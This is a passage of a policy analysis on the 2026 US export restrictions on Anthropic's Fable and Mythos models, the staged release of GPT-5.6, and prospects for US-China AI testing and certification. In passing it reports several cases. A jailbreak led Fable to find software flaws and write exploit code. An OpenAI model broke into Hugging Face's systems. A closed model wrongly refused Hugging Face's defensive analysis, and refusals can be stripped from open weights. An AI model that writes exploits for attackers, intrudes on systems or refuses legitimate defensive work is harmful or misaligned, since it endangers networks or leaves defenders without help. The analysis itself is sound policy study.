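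The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a minor problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit-writing task to eight other models, and all of them could do it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have published evidence against it.

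Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. It works more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, staff support and computing power.

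### What part did testing play?

The order to restrict the models followed a report from Amazon, a private company that invests in Anthropic and helps supply its computing power. CAISI's known contribution came later. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That finding may have helped to end the controls, but if the old safeguards were that strong, it also weakens the case for having imposed the controls.

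On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

No such standard existed for jailbreaks. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four questions:

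- How much more can the user do than with existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does the technique work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
- How easily could someone find the technique?

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things. It might score high on the last question, because it essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Officials could still have disagreed with Anthropic about the score, but they would have had to say which part they disputed.

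### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

OpenAI received a request instead of an order. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, reportedly asked it to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent the government lists of customers and got feedback, but its executives could not explain how officials chose among them.

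CAISI had a clearer role this time. It ran additional tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios reported on 7 July that the administration had cleared the model, and OpenAI released it publicly two days later. A White House official denied that the administration had cleared it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

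The official had a point legally, since the June executive order rules out compulsory approval. In practice, OpenAI held back its best model for two weeks and said the arrangement should not become the long-term default. The government had not yet finished its August framework, and nobody published a threshold that GPT-5.6 had to meet. A foreign ministry could learn that CAISI had tested the model and that OpenAI had then released it, but not what test result would have prevented the release.

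### Was the government right to act?

The best case for the order is that waiting can do more harm than a short shutdown. If criminals had gained full use of a model with Mythos's abilities, switching it off later would not have undone their attacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, oppose the controls but accept that such a model could give a hostile actor real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, regrets that officials had no defined standards but thinks it was good that they acted at all.

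Many security specialists thought the order helped attackers by taking tools away from defenders. More than 170 technology executives made this argument in an open letter. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings and saw only questions a normal defender would ask. Even the NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos, which its analysts had been testing.

Critics also suspected a political motive. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government's gentler treatment of OpenAI fits that suspicion, but OpenAI had been discussing its release with officials before Anthropic's models went offline. Rasser thinks the motive matters less than the lack of a trusted procedure. He wants Congress to create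 a review agency that treats all developers alike and works towards mutual recognition with allies. Foreign regulators could rely on such an agency much more easily than on a secret letter.

### How did allies respond?

G7 leaders met in Évian the following week. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but this cooperation did not protect British users from the restrictions. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access to American models.

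President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that Europeans would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. The same day, he explored ways for Europe to get those models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that the EU avoided a dispute and asked for closer cooperation, and that Macron expected the G7 to create a platform for democracies "to define standards".

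This episode came closer than any other to claim 5, the trade of access for standards. Several allies had just lost access they valued, and some responded by asking for common rules. But Washington does not appear to have offered them access in return for accepting American tests. It restored Fable to users everywhere without publicly asking foreign governments for anything.

Others concluded that Europe needed its own technology. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not build on access that a foreign government could end overnight. It also reports that her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body,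 calls for European preference in public purchasing and European frontier research. It warns that running American models in French data centres would not remove the risk of a cut-off.

Europeans disagreed about whether the order was coercion. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it may have been a legitimate security measure or a disproportionate one, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts support him on intent, since the order covered foreigners everywhere and cut off Americans too. A buyer who lost access would have had the same problem whatever the intent.

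Competitors quickly used the episode in their marketing. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to keep control of their own fate. In the days after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser count both releases as responses to the order. But developers can't build a model like GLM-5.2 in a few days, so the order can have affected at most the timing and marketing.

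### Could other countries manage without American models?

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, published the fullest study of this question in August 2026. They argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the June order showed a foreign government can withdraw that access. Attackers can still use open-weight models or misuse closed ones through ordinary commercial accounts. A country could therefore lose its best defensive tools while attackers keep theirs.

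They cite British tests as evidence on attackers. The best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. They also acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software. For most organisations, then, losing Fable for 18 days was probably less dangerous than neglecting updates for that long.

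Almost no country can build its own frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training the leading models has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, a country that spent $300 million to match the leaders in one year would need more than $1 billion the next. Matching an older model is much cheaper, because better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, the same performance takes about an eighth of the computing power.

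They therefore recommend a cheaper mixture, in which governments use at least two independent suppliers, keep a downloaded open-weight model as a fallback, and have enough of their own chips to run it. They estimate that those chips and data centres would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The fallback has limits. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, and the model is well behind the best American models at hacking. Reports in July that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models are one reason to store the weights locally.

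Their main request to Washington is privileged access for allied defenders, so that national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied countries could keep using a model if the United States had to restrict one again. They also want published criteria for restrictions and advance consultation. Lutnick's list of approved Mythos users was a crude form of privileged access, with no public criteria and only American organisations at first.

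Washington could also use privileged access to spread its tests. It could admit to the scheme only countries that take part in joint evaluations, which would give Britain or Japan something in return for the work. But allies would have to believe that the list would last, which would be difficult because Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time.

Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case. That case may prove an exception, since the government reversed the order within weeks. But they argue that governments tend to reuse their powers, and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 give that some support.

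### More leverage or fewer customers?

The episode showed that Washington can make access to American models conditional. Anthropic changed its safeguards and promised more cooperation with government testers, and OpenAI accepted government review of its first customers. But both companies are American, and no foreign government is known to have accepted an American test, or any other condition, to regain access to Fable.

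Using this power again would also hurt Americans. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so the order shut out its American customers along with everyone else. Companies could build nationality checks or lists of approved customers, which would make the next restriction less harmful to Americans and the threat of one more believable. In the bargaining model, that would make Washington's demands more credible, but buyers would also have to allow for a higher chance of being cut off.

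There is less evidence that buyers have moved away. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* asserts that European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers, and many politicians have said they want to. But no government is known to have cited the episode when making or cancelling a large purchase. Some programmes that people connect with the episode predate it. The European Commission announced its package on chips and cloud computing on 3 June, nine days before the order, and the Emirati model K2 Think, which builds on Qwen, dates from 2025. Britain, Japan and India signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, five months after losing access to Fable.

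Existing dependence on American suppliers also makes it hard for governments to leave them. The Center for a New American Security found in April that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A government that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies will usually still fill it with American chips.

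So far, the evidence for Washington's power over access is stronger than the evidence that buyers are leaving, but six months is a short time to replace a supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Despite its long alliance with Washington, Europe built its own system, Galileo, which did not begin service until 2016.

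## Would China accept American tests or set its own?

Claim 6 is that China either will join an American-led testing regime or can't offer other countries an attractive alternative. China already tests AI services before public release, but mostly for different dangers than CAISI does. In 2026 it agreed to talk with Washington about AI risks, and American officials expected the two sides to compare testing methods. Neither government has offered to accept the other's test results.

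### What China requires before release

China's main rules for chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and companies' internal use. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

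A technical document from February 2024 explains how to do the assessment, and a national standard, GB/T 45654, has covered the same ground since November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. The others include discrimination, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. To pass, a provider needs these results:

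- at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 or more items of training data are acceptable
- at least 90% of the answers to 1,000 or more test questions are acceptable
- the model refuses at least 95% of 300 or more questions that it should refuse
- it refuses no more than 5% of 300 or more questions that it should answer

The last requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything political.

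China has a pass mark and a regulator that can keep a service off the market, neither of which the United States has at the federal level. But China's assessment hardly covers CAISI's main concerns, such as whether a model can break into a company network. It also applies to a complete service, including any filters around the model, and a downloaded model comes without those filters. This may partly explain why a DeepSeek model did so badly in CAISI's tests of malicious requests.

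Foreign developers face the same screening. MacCarthy reports that China has not approved any American model, and that American companies officially don't serve Chinese users. Chinese researchers and company experts still use American models through proxies abroad. The authorities have mostly tolerated this, but more recently they told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws let the United States monitor users' activity.

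### Who tests for frontier risks in China?

Chinese work on the AI risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control is newer and mostly voluntary. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that included testing their models for dangers. In September 2025, a national standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to develop weapons. The framework is guidance and sets no thresholds that developers must stay below.

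The most detailed Chinese scheme comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Their July 2025 framework sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. A model that crosses only a yellow line needs stronger safeguards before release. American companies' own frameworks work in a similar way and cover many of the same dangers.

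China has no single equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which several universities and institutes launched in February 2025, represents the country at international meetings. It is a network whose members do the testing, so a foreign government that wanted a Chinese test result would first have to work out which member to ask.

China has accepted international standards it did not control. It hosted the first meeting of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, in Beijing in 2018. In 2024 it adopted the committee's ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, even though an American body runs the committee's secretariat. China could accept an American testing method in the same way if SC 42 made it an international standard.

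### What China offers other countries

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for a widely recognised safety framework, a system for testing and evaluating AI risks, and the sharing of information about threats. It supports standards work through ISO, the IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency, and promises poorer countries help with computing infrastructure and training. The section on testing is short and doesn't specify any tests.

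At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. President Xi Jinping took up the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific (APEC) leaders that autumn. Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) quotes him as saying the organization could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". By July 2026 its founding members included Kazakhstan. It does not appear to have published a test or a testing standard yet.

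Chinese open-weight models are a more immediate offer. A ministry that adopts Qwen pays nothing for the weights and signs no agreement with Beijing, but it gets no assurance that the model is safe beyond whatever the developer has published. China can offer other countries models, training and a seat in an organisation, but not yet frontier tests to rival CAISI's or UK AISI's. That gap matters less to a government that mainly wants cheap AI, which can take China's offer and ignore both American and Chinese standards.

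China objects to the way Washington organises its partners. After ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA (2026). In September, her colleague Guo Jiakun had been asked whether talks with the United States would be enough. He said China was willing to continue them, but that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. An American-led network whose terms were settled before China joined would fit neither statement.

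### From Beijing to Washington

Chinese and American officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but announced no agreement. The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi agreed to build what Xi calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and officials began to prepare a new AI dialogue. In mid-July MacCarthy thought the dialogue might start within days, but it did not start until September.

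Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the two countries held their first AI dialogue as part of their eighth round of economic and trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent led it. Neither is a specialist in testing, but both handle tariffs and Bessent has a say in chip policy, so the format would at least let the two sides discuss chips and AI safety together.

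Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet. It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence [SI] Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a separate channel for incidents (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). China's official version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), is almost the same, and neither mentions tests.

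Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he ruled out slowing down or sharing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at one to two years, well above most measurements of the gap between the two countries' models.

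Xi's reservation was about American restrictions. In the White House talks he said that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). He also proposed working together to prevent the misuse of AI. Trump does not want to open American AI to China, and Xi does not want the United States to treat China as a threat. A shared testing programme would require both to compromise somewhat on these points.

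### What Shenzhen produced

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. This is the clearest American statement that testing belongs in the talks. But exchanging methods is much less than accepting each other's results, and Bessent added that there should be "no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

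Neither government has published much about testing from the meeting on 19 November. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), which CAC also posted on its website, reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farming and energy as areas for cooperation. The two agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The Chinese account doesn't mention tests or the incident channel.

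American officials described more than that. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. But the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought at least minimal limits on AI would be good. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026) in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He also told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

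The incident channel does not seem to be working yet. In mid-November VOA, citing Reuters, reported that it was not operational and that the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Neither government appears to have announced the channel's opening since. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, said the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, but no public account of its results has emerged.

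Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, calls the channel a good first step but points out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and that an idea that has become American policy is an obstacle. China's rules already include a compulsory step before release, while the American framework is voluntary, so the United States would have more to change.

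### Testing the weights without permission

The United States can test most of the leading Chinese models without Beijing's agreement. CAISI can download the weights, run the models on its own computers and publish the results, as it did with models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Developers can't refuse, and testers can examine a model more closely than they could through a paid service. This is the only one of the three routes in use.

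The main weakness is timing. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Outside testers had only those 11 days to examine the public service while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. At one byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. If CAISI found something alarming in August, it could warn users and help defenders prepare, but Moonshot could no longer withdraw the model.

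Test results also go out of date when users change the model. Someone can retrain K3 for a few days to remove its refusals, and CAISI's findings about its safeguards would not apply to the new version. Findings about its capabilities would last longer, though more training could increase those capabilities too.

This route also depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish weights. MacCarthy wrote in July that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users, for fear that the United States would use them to attack Chinese networks. Moonshot still released K3's weights about two weeks later. If Beijing did close its best models, CAISI would lose this access just when they were becoming more dangerous.

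### Making American hosts ask for a certificate

MacCarthy's own proposal would require companies that distribute models, such as cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face, to make sure that foreign open-weight models had passed American safety tests before hosting them. A neutral standards body would write the tests, which would cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would carry them out. The tests would also be mandatory for American models.

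Suppose Alibaba finishes a new version of Qwen. An auditor downloads it, runs the tests and issues a certificate that includes the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. When someone uploads the model to Hugging Face, the site computes the fingerprint and checks it against the list of certificates. Alibaba wouldn't have to cooperate, since anyone with the weights could submit them. But someone would have to pay for the test, and if one host paid, every other host could use the certificate for free.

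Because Hugging Face serves developers around the world, a programmer in São Paulo would also find only certified models there. That would spread American tests to other countries without relying on chips or agreements between governments.

The fingerprint is also a weakness because changing one parameter changes it, and users publish modified versions of popular models all the time. Auditors could not keep up if every modified version needed its own test, but if modified versions inherit the original's certificate, someone can remove the safeguards and still pass the check. A host could accept small changes and retest large ones, but it would need a reliable way to tell them apart.

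Once a model is public, a host can delete only its own copy. Companies that have downloaded K3 can keep running it, and users can get the weights from ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site, or from each other. A certificate would therefore influence law-abiding businesses that prefer convenient sources, but a criminal group could avoid it in an afternoon. The rule might also be challenged in court. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though judges might treat model weights differently.

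### Closing the market to untested models

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) goes further and would require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country, to pass the tests before anyone could offer it in the United States. Regulators could withdraw a model later if new flaws appeared. The article responds to the objection that Beijing would refuse by noting that China already screens all models, including American ones, before the public can use them.

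This would put more pressure on developers than a hosting rule, because it would also cover paid services and software built on Chinese models. An American bank could not buy a K3 subscription or an app that ran on K3 until the model had passed. Moonshot earns money from such customers, so it would have a reason to submit its next model early. A developer that mainly gives its weights away would lose less.

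Much of the harm from restricting Chinese models would fall on American users. MacCarthy lists the search company Perplexity, the coding tool Cursor, the delivery company DoorDash and the legal software company Harvey among those using Chinese models. When US officials considered restrictions in July, 179 AI companies signed a letter against restricting Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic didn't sign, but it also opposed a blanket ban on open weights. It supported safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

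Hugging Face's experience shows how a slow test could hinder cyber defence. After an OpenAI model broke into its systems in 2026, the company asked an American closed model to help analyse the attack. The model refused because its safeguards wrongly classified the request as attempted hacking. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. If GLM-5.2 had still been waiting for a certificate, the company would have had to find an alternative.

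Closing a market to a model works no better than hosting rules once the model's weights are in circulation. Regulators can inspect a bank's software and fine the bank, but they can't easily see what a small company or a private person runs on a rented server. They also have no authority over users in other countries. People in Lagos could still download a Chinese model that failed the American test. The failure might put some of them off, but a low price might attract others.

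The purpose of the restrictions would affect how Beijing and others saw them. Some officials wanted to restrict K3 because they believed Moonshot had trained it on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denies this, and Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying Fable 5 came out too late to have much influence. A restriction on those grounds would apply only to Chinese companies. A test that also stopped American models would be harder to dismiss as protectionism, but Washington does not yet have such a test for its own developers.

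### Do the chip controls bring China to the table?

Supporters of the controls can argue that a country short of chips has something to gain from talks, and that Washington could relax the controls in return for testing. Xi's behaviour in Shenzhen gives this argument some support. Two days after BIS announced its rule on remote access, he met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls".

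The two countries have also imposed export controls on each other before. In September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month later China responded with broad controls on rare earths, the minerals used in magnets and electronics. Both sides then suspended these measures under a truce that now runs until 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

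That precedent shows that China will bargain over American controls, but in return it gave up a restriction on minerals. As long as it can offer minerals or farm purchases, it has little need to offer access to its AI models. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen or in China's official account. Trump told Fox News that week that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, and he did not ask for tests in return. Chinese companies have also ordered few of the H200s they are allowed to buy, so looser chip controls may be worth less to Beijing than supporters assume.

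The timing of the talks doesn't fit the argument very well either. The May summit and the September agreement came after Washington had loosened its policy and approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China. The tighter rule came in November, and the Shenzhen meeting produced less on AI than the Washington meeting had. But two summits are too few to show a pattern, and China may have agreed to talk because it was still short of chips.

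### Or do they destroy trust?

Opponents think shared testing needs trust, which the controls destroy. China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who wants the United States to take concrete steps to undo the damage. Global Times is a state newspaper and would be expected to take this view, but the threat of countermeasures came from the ministry itself.

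Even so, China did not cancel the summit or withdraw from the AI dialogue over the rule. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably narrowed, but she dated the change to a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She thinks Chinese officials see infighting in Washington and don't know whom to talk to. A more consistent American policy might solve that problem without changing the controls.

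Rivals have also accepted arms inspections without trusting each other first. Under a 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for years. Western governments were restricting computer exports to the Soviet Union when the treaty took effect, and they kept some of those restrictions until the 1990s. However, inspectors could count missiles without learning how to copy them, whereas a tester with full access to an unreleased model could learn how to build a better one or find weaknesses to attack.

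Beijing will probably refuse to let a rival inspect its unreleased models, and it would therefore have good reasons to do so even without the export controls. Washington would refuse for the same reasons, and Trump has come close to saying so. If CAISI asked to examine Alibaba's next model before release, China could ask to examine OpenAI's, and it is hard to imagine the NSA agreeing.

The two governments could instead agree on a method and each test its own models, which is closer to what Bessent described. China would not have to admit American inspectors or recognise a CAISI certificate. American testers could check many of the Chinese results by downloading the weights and repeating the tests. Chinese testers could not do the same with Claude or GPT, because the weights are secret and the companies don't officially serve China. Beijing would have to trust the American results unless Washington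 let Chinese testers use the finished models.
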